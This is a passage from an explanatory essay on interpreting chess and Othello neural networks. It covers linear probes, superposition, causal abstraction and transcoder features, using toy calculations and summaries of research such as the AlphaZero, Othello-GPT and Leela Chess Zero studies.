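Let a and b be independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the network's value be v = a × b. For instance, a could record whether White has a certain outpost and b whether the game has reached the endgame, so that the outpost helps in one phase and hurts in the other. A network can compute this product with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

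h₂ = max(0, −a − b)

v = h₁ + h₂ − 1

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

A probe of the layer that holds a and b recovers each of them with an r² of 1, but the best weighted sum of a and b predicts the value v with an r² of 0. Because the features are independent, the best weight for a is the covariance of a and v divided by the variance of a. That covariance is the average of a × v = a²b = b, and b averages zero. The same calculation gives a weight of zero for b, so the best weighted sum is the constant 0. Adding curved functions of a and b instead would not help, because any function of a feature with only two values can be written as a straight line.

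In the previous section, a weighted sum explained two-thirds of a similar product because a and b were 0 or 1. If a and b are recoded as −1 and +1, that product becomes (1 + a + b + ab)/4, which includes the additive terms a and b, whereas the product here has only the interaction term ab.

### A network that keeps only the sum

Now suppose that a network computes n independent terms, t₁ to tₙ, each with variance σ². Its next layer keeps only their sum s, which is also the network's value. The value is exactly additive, but this layer doesn't store any term separately. With two terms, for example, a sum of 5 could come from 4 and 1 or from 2 and 3.

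A probe for t₁ has only s to work with. The r² of a prediction from a single number is the squared correlation:

r² = Cov(t₁, s)² / (Var(t₁) × Var(s))

Since the terms are independent, t₁ covaries only with its own part of the sum, so Cov(t₁, s) = σ². The variances add up to Var(s) = nσ². This gives

r² = σ⁴ / (σ² × nσ²) = 1/n

With six terms, the probe scores 0.17. Real evaluation terms tend to be correlated, because a player who is winning often has more material, more mobility and a safer king. If every pair of terms has correlation ρ, then

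Cov(t₁, s) = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Var(s) = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

r² = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

| Number of terms | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

As the number of terms grows, the score approaches ρ instead of zero. A researcher who finds an r² of 0.42 for king safety might conclude that the layer holds a rough version of king safety, even though it holds only the sum of the terms.

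If the terms are independent but have different variances, each term's probe score equals its share of the variance of s. In Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, material accounted for 57% of the variance and king safety for 9%. If those terms were independent, a layer that encoded only the total would give probe scores of 0.57 for material and 0.09 for king safety, even though the program adds both terms in the same way.

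How well a probe recovers a term doesn't show whether the network adds terms together. A probe can perfectly decode the product network's features, which that network doesn't add, but can only partly recover the terms that the sum network does add.

### Terms that the network does not use

A probe can also succeed on a term that plays no part in the value. Take a further term u that the sum leaves out but that has the same variance and the same correlation ρ with each of the n terms. Its covariance with s is nρσ², so a probe for u scores

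r² = nρ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For six terms and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.22. When the six terms are independent, the value for a term that the network does add is lower, at 0.17.

Activations can also contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never use. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model chooses between answers 0 and 1. The correct answer, Z, is equally likely to be either. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. Adding 2 to the second score gives Z exactly, but that score is always below 0, so the model always picks answer 0.

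Something similar happens in chess networks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's network on data with no positions that had a certain feature, such as only one side having a pair of knights. For the less important features, probes of these networks were still about as accurate as probes of the normal one. The likely reason is that the feature depends only on where the pieces are, and the layer they probed still carries much of that information.

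Pálsson and Björnsson measured each feature's importance by playing 9,000 games between each restricted network and the normal one. The network that had never seen a bishop-pair advantage was 21.7 Elo points weaker, and the one without knight pairs was 10.0 points weaker. Yet probes of the normal network decoded the two features almost equally well. The correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.7, but this estimate is rough because it covers only six features. They acknowledge that removing positions may also have deprived the networks of other knowledge.

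### Running the probe in reverse

Probe scores for different terms are hard to compare even when the terms leave nothing unexplained. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed a speech model and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They write that these accuracies don't definitively show which of the two matters more to the representation.

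Their alternative, the encoding probe, predicts the activations from all the features together. It then removes one feature at a time and records how much the error rises. Suppose the probe receives the six terms and u in the six-term example with ρ = 0.3. Removing u does not change the error, but removing t₁ leaves about 5% of the variance of s unexplained. The encoding probe therefore distinguishes a term in the sum from one that only correlates with it.

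However, the regression that Shen and colleagues use assumes that each activation is a weighted sum of features, which the ordinary probe does not assume. If an activation equals a × b, with a and b as in the product network, this regression finds no contribution from either feature unless the researcher adds their product to the list of features.

### What the AlphaZero probes found

McGrath and colleagues probed for 93 concepts taken from Stockfish 8, including each main term for either player and for different phases of the game. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the side to move can take the opponent's queen. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in the network's training.

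Each linear probe minimised

mean squared error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

Without the penalty (λ between 0.003 and 0.01), a probe with 16,384 weights trained on 100,000 positions could fit chance patterns in the data. For yes/no concepts, the probe passed the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and the examples were balanced so that guessing scored 0 and perfect accuracy scored 1.

The baselines were the raw board, random numbers and the untrained network. The probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere. The probing procedure is the same before and after training, so a higher score after training must come from a change in the network.

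A higher score means that a layer has made information about the concept more accessible to an observer who can use only weighted sums, as McGrath and colleagues explain in their 2022 article. The layer cannot have added information about the concept, because the board already determines every concept on the list.

| Concept | Probe result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 training steps onward |
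| Can the side to move take the opponent's queen? | High accuracy, rising over the first layers |
| Could the opponent give mate if it had the move? | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
| Stockfish 8's threats term | Relatively low r², peaking early and then falling |
| Stockfish 8's material and imbalance terms | r² peaks early and then falls in well-trained networks |
| Number of own pawns on the colour of one's only bishop | Low accuracy even at its peak |

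The result for the total score is impressive for a network trained without Stockfish's evaluation or human games, but it doesn't show that the network computes Stockfish's terms. Any good estimate of who is winning will correlate with Stockfish's score, and AlphaZero's network has to produce such an estimate. None of the baselines distinguishes a network that computes Stockfish's terms from one that estimates who is winning in another way.

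The same concern applies to single terms, because in the sum network the total alone predicts a term moderately well. A simple control would be to predict each term from the network's value and compare the score with the probe's. If the value alone gives 0.42 for king safety and the activations give 0.45, the probe has found little besides the network's overall evaluation.

The r² also depends on how much a concept varies. McGrath and colleagues could decode either player's material, counted with textbook piece values, from every layer and even before training, but they could decode the difference between the two players' material only after training. They attribute this to the penalty, which limits the probe to a small part of the board or the activations.

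Part of the reason may also be arithmetic. Suppose each player's material has a standard deviation of 10 pawns, mostly because both sides lose pieces as the game goes on, and a probe predicts it with an r² of 0.98. Each prediction's error then has a variance of 2. If the errors are independent, subtracting one prediction from the other gives the difference in material with an error variance of 4. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2 pawns, its variance is also 4, so the r² for the difference is 0.

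### Why scores fall in later layers

The fall for threats, material and imbalance surprised McGrath and colleagues, who offer two explanations. The network may use the information in further calculations and then discard it, or may encode it in a nonlinear way that a linear probe misses. Either way, they think these concepts are probably intermediate steps that do not feed directly into the value or the choice of move.

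Discarding information is normal in both networks that add and networks that multiply. The hidden units h₁ and h₂ of the product network can also produce a sum, because h₁ − h₂ = a + b. The scores for a probe of a are then as follows:

| Where the probe is applied | Output is a × b | Output is a + b |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with a and b | 1 | 1 |
| Layer with h₁ and h₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output | 0 | 0.5 |

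When a and b have opposite signs, both hidden units are 0, so no probe can recover which feature is +1. The probe's score drops by the same amount in both networks, and both networks' outputs depend on a. A drop in score between layers is therefore no evidence about whether a network adds terms together, and only weak evidence about whether a term matters.

In 2022, McGrath and colleagues noted that they could not decode imbalance from the last of the 20 main layers. They considered this consistent with imbalance having no direct role in the evaluation, which its tiny weight in their value regression also suggested. But Stockfish's material score also becomes harder to decode in the later layers, even though it strongly predicts the network's value. So the value regression supports their conclusion about imbalance better than the falling probe score does.

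### Positions where a queen can be taken

McGrath and colleagues also examined the test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score, at layer 10 of the fully trained network, had the largest squared errors. They selected the top 0.05%, about 15 of the 30,000 positions. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

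Their explanation is that Stockfish's search resolves unfinished exchanges, while AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through one, so AlphaZero's network has to account for the pending capture.

This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that McGrath and colleagues tried, and they did not adjust the cutoff. Queens are rarely open to capture in human games, so 12 out of 12 is unlikely to be a coincidence. The pattern also suggests that the probe was not reading a stored copy of Stockfish's score. The probe was trained to reproduce that score, but its largest errors occur in positions that there is reason to expect AlphaZero's network to evaluate differently.

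However, these 12 positions cannot explain the rest of the error. McGrath and colleagues expect many of the other errors to be simple failures of the probe.

### Detection and pricing

A probe for an engine's term does assume that the engine's way of bundling facts into a score is a natural unit, one that the network might also use. Stockfish's threats term shows why this assumption can fail. In simplified form, it is

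threats = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …

Each d is the number of threats of one kind, and each p is the bonus for a threat of that kind. Finding the threats is detection, and choosing the bonuses is pricing. The Stockfish 12 code that Debian distributes includes these prices, in the engine's internal units:

| Threat | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Safe pawn attacks a piece | 173 | 94 |
| Knight or bishop attacks a rook | 89 | 119 |
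| Knight or bishop attacks a queen | 79 | 162 |
| Rook attacks a queen | 58 | 43 |

Detection depends mostly on the rules of chess. A queen is either under attack or not, and any strong player has reason to notice. Stockfish's developers chose the weights for that one engine. In the middlegame, Stockfish adds less than a third as much for a bishop's attack on a queen as the 277 units it adds for a passed pawn one step from promotion. The weight for the attack can be this low because Stockfish's search will find the capture if the queen can be taken. AlphaZero's network probably needs a much higher weight when the capture is available immediately, as in the 12 positions.

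The forum post *asot natural abstractions and alphazero* connects the AlphaZero results with the natural abstractions hypothesis, roughly the idea that different learning systems arrive at similar concepts. The successful probes for queen captures and mate threats support this idea for facts about the board. They are much weaker evidence on whether a network would also arrive at the weights Stockfish assigns to its evaluation terms.

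McGrath and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that the threats term combines the presence of threats with a subjective assessment of their value, and that AlphaZero's assessment may differ. But weighting threats differently from Stockfish does not by itself lower the probe's score. If a layer holds the count of each kind of threat in linearly decodable form, the probe can apply Stockfish's weights to those counts. The score falls only if the layer has already combined the counts, or if something keeps the probe from using them.

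For example, let d₁ count attacks by safe pawns and d₂ count attacks on queens by rooks. Stockfish's middlegame prices are 173 and 58, or roughly 3 to 1. Suppose the network's own prices are 1 to 3, and the two counts are independent with equal variance. If the layer holds only the network's total, d₁ + 3d₂, the probe for Stockfish's total, 3d₁ + d₂, scores

r² = (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)² / ((3² + 1²) × (1² + 3²)) = 36/100

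| What the layer holds | Probe for Stockfish's total | Probe for d₁ | Probe for d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the network's total | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The network detects every threat in both cases.

The penalty on the weights can also keep a probe from using information that the activations contain. McGrath and colleagues imagine activations that mark a capturable queen on the square where it stands. Adding up the activations for all 64 squares would detect every such queen, but the penalty pushes the weights toward zero for squares where a queen can rarely be captured.

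A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one square's activation is 1 in a share q of positions and 0 otherwise, and the concept is 1 whenever the activation is. Leaving aside the constant b, a weight w on this square contributes q(1 − w)² to the error and λw to the penalty. The total is smallest at

w = 1 − λ/(2q)

or at w = 0 if this is negative. With λ = 0.01, the probe gives no weight to a square that is active in fewer than 0.5% of positions, and only half the correct weight to one that is active in 1%. A threats score that the network spreads over many squares and kinds of attack could get a low r² for this reason alone.

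### Probing for the parts

Someone who defends probing can accept all of this. A probe tests whether a weighted sum of the network's activations can recover a piece of information, and a researcher who claims only that assumes nothing about how the network computes its value. Comparisons between layers and training steps are also still informative when the handcrafted engine's weights are arbitrary, because the concept stays fixed while the layer or training step changes.

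If a probe for a bundle of facts scores poorly, the researcher can still probe for its parts. In the table above, the low score of 0.36 leaves open whether the network detects threats at all, but the scores for d₁ and d₂ show that the layer carries a lot of information about attacks on queens and little about attacks by pawns. For independent counts with equal variance, the square root of the ratio between those scores also gives the ratio between the network's weights, which here is √(0.90/0.10), or 3 to 1.

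The narrower probes on AlphaZero succeeded in this way. McGrath and colleagues decoded queen captures and mate threats much more accurately than they decoded Stockfish's threats term, and concluded that the network does compute threats. They suggest that the threats term's low score is at least partly due to a spread-out representation, which the penalty makes harder to decode.

*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) repeated the method on open-source Leela Chess Zero networks, which have the same general design. It used eight yes/no concepts, including whether either queen can be taken, and a control with random labels. The results closely resembled those for AlphaZero. The networks first learned to represent whether the player was in check, and soon afterwards whether a queen was under threat. All eight concepts are facts about the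 board and don't include any engine's weights.

The method can also be used to test for non-additive concepts, since a concept can be any function of the position, including a product of two terms or a condition on several pieces. A mate threat is an interaction between pieces, as in the example with the rook, the pawns and the bishop, and a linear probe detects mate threats well. A researcher who suspects that a network combines king safety with the number of attackers can probe for that combination directly.

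But the researcher has to think of a combination before probing for it. Stockfish's thirteen terms form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, and the terms in each can be combined in many ways. The more combinations someone tries, the more likely one is to score well by chance or because it correlates with something else.

Stockfish's code already lists the parts of the threats term. McGrath and colleagues' concepts include forks, pins and possible captures on eight particular squares, but they do not divide the threats score into its bonuses. Probing for each bonus, with and without the sparsity penalty, would help show whether AlphaZero's network misses some threats, gives them different values or spreads them over too many activations for a sparse probe to capture.

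## What if a concept is present but not as a single direction?

If a layer had only two activations, each game position would be a point on a plane, and the two weights in a linear probe's weighted sum would define an arrow on that plane. Moving a point along the arrow would change the probe's prediction, but moving it at right angles would not. The same geometry applies to thousands of activations, so researchers describe a linearly decodable concept as a direction in activation space. A low probe score means that no direction matches the concept as the researcher defined it. The layer may still hold the information in another form, or it may have a direction for a slightly different concept.

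### Shared units, crowded layers and circles

In this research, a feature is any property of the input that a network's activations represent, whether or not people have a name for it. In a distributed encoding, many units together represent a feature, and each unit also helps represent other features. In the toy network with activations u = a + b and w = a − b, a single unit predicts a with an r² of only 0.5 if the two features are independent and have equal variance, but a linear probe of both units recovers a exactly. Distributed encoding is therefore a problem for inspecting units one at a time, but not for linear probing.

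Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has activations, causes more trouble. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, and three yes/no features. Each active feature adds its arrow to the point (x, y). The arrows are (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C, evenly spaced around a circle. The readout for a feature is x times the first number in its arrow plus y times the second.

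| Active features | Point (x, y) | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.25 on these readings identifies the active features in every case except when all three are active. If each feature is active in 10% of positions, independently of the others, all three are active in about one position in a thousand. Without the threshold, the best weighted sum of x and y predicts each feature with an r² of only 2/3. More generally, with n independent features and d activations, the average r² of linear probes cannot exceed d/n, however the network arranges the arrows. Superposition works well for features that are rarely active together, and many chess patterns are like this.

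Some features need several dimensions. Suppose a network represents the direction from which a piece attacks the king as a point (x, y) on a circle: (0, 1) for north, (0.71, 0.71) for north-east, (1, 0) for east and so on. Identifying the direction generally takes both numbers. A researcher might then probe for whether the attack is diagonal. The four diagonal points and the four others have the same average, (0, 0), so if all eight directions are equally common, the best weighted sum of x and y has an r² of 0. Yet x and y fully determine whether the attack is diagonal, because 4x²y² equals 1 for every diagonal attack and 0 for every other.

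### Black and white, or mine and yours

Researchers found a real case of a hidden concept in a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses between two of the mover's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move from a list of earlier moves. The model never received a board, and it did not estimate who was winning, so it is not a value network. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

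To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error on a network with random parameters. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses that name for the broader idea that models trained on lists of Othello moves can form a representation of the board.

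A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model but labeled discs "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's) instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly.

| Labels | Probe | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
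|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 0.4% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same result, with an error of 0.5%. It explains that the model alternates between playing Black and playing White, and that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

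A truth table shows why the labels matter so much. Let q be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is.

| Player to move | Disc is | q | s | Colour | q × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | black | +1 |
| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | white | −1 |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | white | −1 |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black | +1 |

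If the network has a direction for q, a linear probe for "mine" only has to read it. The colour is the product of q and s, which is an exclusive-or. The disc is white if exactly one of the statements "the disc is mine" and "Black is to move" is true. When all four rows are equally common, no weighted sum of q and s predicts the colour at all, as in the product network of the previous section.

Linear probes for colour still did better than always guessing "empty", probably because they could identify empty squares, which both sets of labels treat alike. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that are occupied, or 23.5% of all squares. That lies between the 20.4% and 25.0% in the table, so the linear probes seem to have learned which squares were empty and little about the colours.

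Nanda and colleagues had other reasons to think that the model itself uses "mine" and "yours". Some of its attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. Pushing the activations along the new directions changed which moves the model predicted, as if the discs now belonged to the other player.

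### The same mistake with engine terms

Stockfish's handwritten evaluation subtracts Black's mobility from White's, but AlphaZero's value is for the side to move. Monroe and colleagues also flip the board, so the input to their networks always shows the position from that side's perspective. Suppose such a network has a direction for m, the mobility lead of the side to move. White's lead is m when White is to move and −m when Black is. If the two cases are equally common and otherwise alike, a linear probe for White's lead scores 0, while a probe for m scores 1. A researcher who probed only for White's lead would wrongly conclude that the network ignores mobility.

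Other conditions can reverse a term in the same way, as the phase of the game does for Stockfish's bonus for some knight outposts. A simple check is to divide the positions by the suspected condition and fit a separate probe to each group. In Othello, linear probes for black and white would succeed if they were fitted separately to positions with Black to move and positions with White to move, because the colour is q in one group and −q in the other.

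Squaring a quantity makes it much harder for a linear probe to recover if the quantity can be both positive and negative. Stockfish squares king danger, which is never negative. Suppose a network has a direction for king danger itself, and danger is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. A linear probe along that direction would predict the square with an r² of 0.94. If the quantity were instead spread evenly between −1 and +1, the r² would be 0.

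Nanda and colleagues call the general danger "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of the distance or a linear representation of its square. The second description may be more natural because Newton's law uses the square.

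If any relabeling were allowed, someone could simply name whatever direction the probe found. The labels "mine" and "yours" are convincing because they are simple, follow from the rules of the game and work for all 64 squares at once. A new definition of king safety would need similar support. Even so, when a linear probe for an engine term fails, the concept may be missing or the engine's definition may be the wrong one. The same doubt applies to the fall in some of AlphaZero's probe scores in later layers.

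### What stronger probes cost

The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues found the colours without anyone having to think of the right labels, because a probe with one hidden layer can multiply q by s. But the probe may have done the multiplication itself, so its success doesn't show that the network ever represents colour.

Li and colleagues tested their probes on a network with random parameters as a control. Switching from linear to nonlinear probes on that network lowered the best error only from 26.7% to 25.4%. The probes were therefore too weak to work out the board from the moves, so the trained network must have done most of that computation.

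This control gives less protection in chess, because a value network receives the board as its input. If the piece positions can still be recovered from a layer, a strong enough probe can compute any term from them. In the extreme case, the probe could recover the positions and run Stockfish's own code on them. It would predict every Stockfish term perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained, and reveal nothing about how the network evaluates a position.

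Researchers have proposed several safeguards, such as testing how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels or plotting its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) say in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the debate over how strong a probe should be was never settled. For chess, it would be reasonable to compare probes of several sizes on the trained network, an untrained one and the raw board. If a small nonlinear probe does well only on the trained network, the network has at least made the concept easy to extract.

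### When any algorithm fits any network

The same difficulty returns when researchers intervene on a network instead of only reading it. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first decides whether the king is exposed, k, and then combines k with the rest of the position. A test proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Run the network on positions A and B and record one layer's activations for each.
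2. Convert both sets of activations to new coordinates with an invertible function, called an alignment map, so that one coordinate is supposed to hold k.
3. Replace A's value of that coordinate with B's, convert back and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm gives for A with B's value of k.

Researchers train the map to produce as many matches as possible, and they usually restrict it to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. If the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network, given five assumptions:

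- The possible inputs are countable, as chess positions are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, and so gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

The second assumption ensures that each input has a unique set of activations, and the third ensures that every output can be produced by some set of activations. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify the input from its activations and, after the swap, choose activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map itself carries out the algorithm.

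A network whose value is a × b might multiply a by b directly or compute the product from their sum and difference, as the toy network can. Under the five assumptions, unrestricted maps would match both algorithms to the network perfectly, so the test could not distinguish them. This does not weaken the earlier tests for additivity, because they compare only terms and outputs. The assumptions also do not always hold. In the previous section's product network, for example, the hidden units had identical values for the two inputs with opposite signs.

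Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Nonlinear maps reached a 100% match on language models with random parameters and also succeeded on two small trained models that never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model with 410 million parameters.

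The best reply to the theorem is that a useful map should work on inputs it was not trained on. The proof shows only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues raise this point. Their nonlinear map did poorly when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. But it did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set is not a sufficient safeguard. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the choice of maps with an older problem in philosophy: if any mapping from physical states to computational steps counts, it becomes too easy to say that a system carries out a computation. They think generalisation and prediction are the most promising route to an answer.

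Another obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that these can mislead too. For a small example, take a layer with two activations, g and s, where the value is simply s. Let g be +1 if White has castled and −1 if not, and suppose that later layers ignore it. A researcher chooses the linear map

p = g, r = s − 5g

A position with g = −1 and s = 2 has p = −1 and r = 7. Replacing p with +1 from another position and converting back gives s = 7 + 5 = 12. This change in value from 2 to 12 makes castling look very important, even though the network never uses g. It happens because the map connects a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

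Sutter, Yao and colleagues found something similar in a language model that adds two-digit numbers. A slightly extended linear map seemed to locate the carried 1. Yet removing the two dimensions it found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not use those dimensions for the carry.

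### Features that come from the network

Probes and alignment maps both start from a concept that a person has chosen. Other methods extract features from the network first, and people try to name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. A transcoder does something similar for a layer's calculation. It takes the layer's input and approximates its output as

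output ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is a learned direction, and nearly all the z's are 0 for any one input. There can be many more directions than activations, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition. Although the formula is a sum, it doesn't require the network's value to be a sum of the features, because later layers can combine them in any way.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied this approach to BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and 1,024 activations for each square. For every layer they trained a transcoder and a similar replacement for the attention operation. Each has 16,384 features, with 30 active on any one square. Across all 15 layers, that makes almost half a million features.

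The replacements reproduce the network only roughly, explaining more than 60% of the variance of each part's output. Lin and colleagues report this figure for each part separately, not for a network that runs on all the replacements at once, where the errors could accumulate.

Three chess players rated each feature from 1 to 5 on how consistent the positions that activated it were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual units. The researchers also wrote rules for some features and checked them automatically. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule fits. The last column gives the closest counterpart in Stockfish's handwritten evaluation.

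| Feature is active on | Precision | Recall | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A square with an enemy knight | 100% | 100% | One piece in the material count |
| A square that one's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% | One square in the mobility count |
| An enemy piece that one's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% | One bonus in the threats term |
| A square next to the enemy king where one's own queen can give check | 83.5% | 33.1% | One ingredient of king danger |
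| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% | None; the search finds the mate |
| Every square, when the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% | The total score |

Most of these features are finer parts of engine terms. For example, adding up the squares that each piece can reach would give something close to mobility, and a linear probe could do that addition. The features detect facts about the board, but nothing in the table corresponds to the weights that Stockfish's developers gave those facts. The feature for a high predicted value is an exception, since it represents the network's overall evaluation rather than a part of it. A separate feature responds to values below −0.8.

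The mate-threat feature misses nine out of ten cases that fit its rule. Such low recall suggests that the network, or the method, splits a human concept into several narrower ones. A linear probe can combine many narrow features, which may be why McGrath and colleagues could decode mate threats from AlphaZero so well.

Some functions are also spread over several layers. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the squares a bishop controls, and their directions are very similar. In one position, White could mate at once with queen to h7, supported by a bishop on d3. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%. Cutting off the bishop's contribution to h7 in all three features lowered the probability to 23.4%, and suppressing the features more strongly lowered it to 0.7%.

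In the same position, the white pawn on g2 has no part in the mate, but removing it raised the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 91.7%. Switching off the "own pawn" feature on g2 raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network gave too much weight to White's defensive needs. Even a feature as simple as "there is a pawn here" can have a large effect that depends on the rest of the board.

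Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of single features and found that the probability of the network's preferred move changed almost linearly, with an average correlation of 0.96. This is not evidence of additivity, because the product a × b also changes linearly as a varies if b stays fixed. Testing for an interaction would require varying two features together. The experiments also measured move probabilities, so they do not show how the features affect the network's value.

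Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder with 8,192 features per layer on two middle layers of a network that predicts human moves. It reproduced the layers' standardised outputs with an error of 1.6%, much lower than the loss in BT4, but the two figures are hard to compare directly. They report a sparsity of 0.90. If that is the share of inactive features, about 800 were active on each square, compared with 30 in BT4.

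They published descriptions of 38 features, chosen only by their place in an arbitrary order, and labelled six of them "not interpretable". Many of the others are finer parts of engine terms, such as a square where a knight can give check or a square that blocks an enemy pawn. Some have no counterpart in Stockfish's evaluation, such as a queenside square for a knight in positions from the Queen's Gambit opening. Others seem to be mixtures. For example, one responds to either a rook in the corner or a possible move of a central pawn. The descriptions are based on the positions that activate each feature most strongly, without checks like those for BT4. Because this network learned from human games, human-looking features are less surprising here than in a network that learned from self-play.

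Neither study found a feature that looks like Stockfish's mobility or king safety as a whole. This is only weak evidence that the networks have none. A sparse method tends to find features that are usually off, whereas mobility has some value in almost every position. Lin and colleagues mention that features active much of the time are among the hardest to interpret, so a graded term could be among them. Each transcoder feature has only one direction, so a concept that needs several dimensions, such as the direction of an attack in the earlier example, could also appear as several separate features.

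### Concepts taught to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players might not have yet. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, describes their method. They first compared positions with and without a known idea to find its concept vector, which is a direction in AlphaZero's activations. The known ideas included Stockfish concepts such as open files and space. For new concepts, they collected positions where the current AlphaZero chose a different move from a version 75 Elo points weaker, since AlphaZero must have learned whatever separates the two late in training. They then kept the vectors that seemed new and teachable.

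Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved more puzzles with similar concepts, 36 to 48 in all. All four did better on the second set. This is encouraging, but practice or an easier second set could also explain the improvement, and four players are a small sample.

These concepts don't resemble engine terms or parts of those terms. One of them is strongly related to two familiar ideas, recapturing a piece and White's advantage in space, but the example shows a more specific plan. AlphaZero plays a bishop to g5, and Black can drive it back to e3 by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop could have gone directly to e3, but the pawn move makes Black's later advance on the f-file less effective. In one line that follows, White is better with the pawn on h6, but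 Black would be much better if it were still on h7.

The Lichess post questions how much the grandmasters learned about the concept itself. It points out that strong players often know the idea behind a move but miss a critical reply several moves later, so AlphaZero's better calculation may explain the difference. If so, the vector may mark positions where a certain kind of calculation succeeds, and the grandmasters could recognise such a position and still choose the wrong move.

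## When is it right to say that a network contains a concept?

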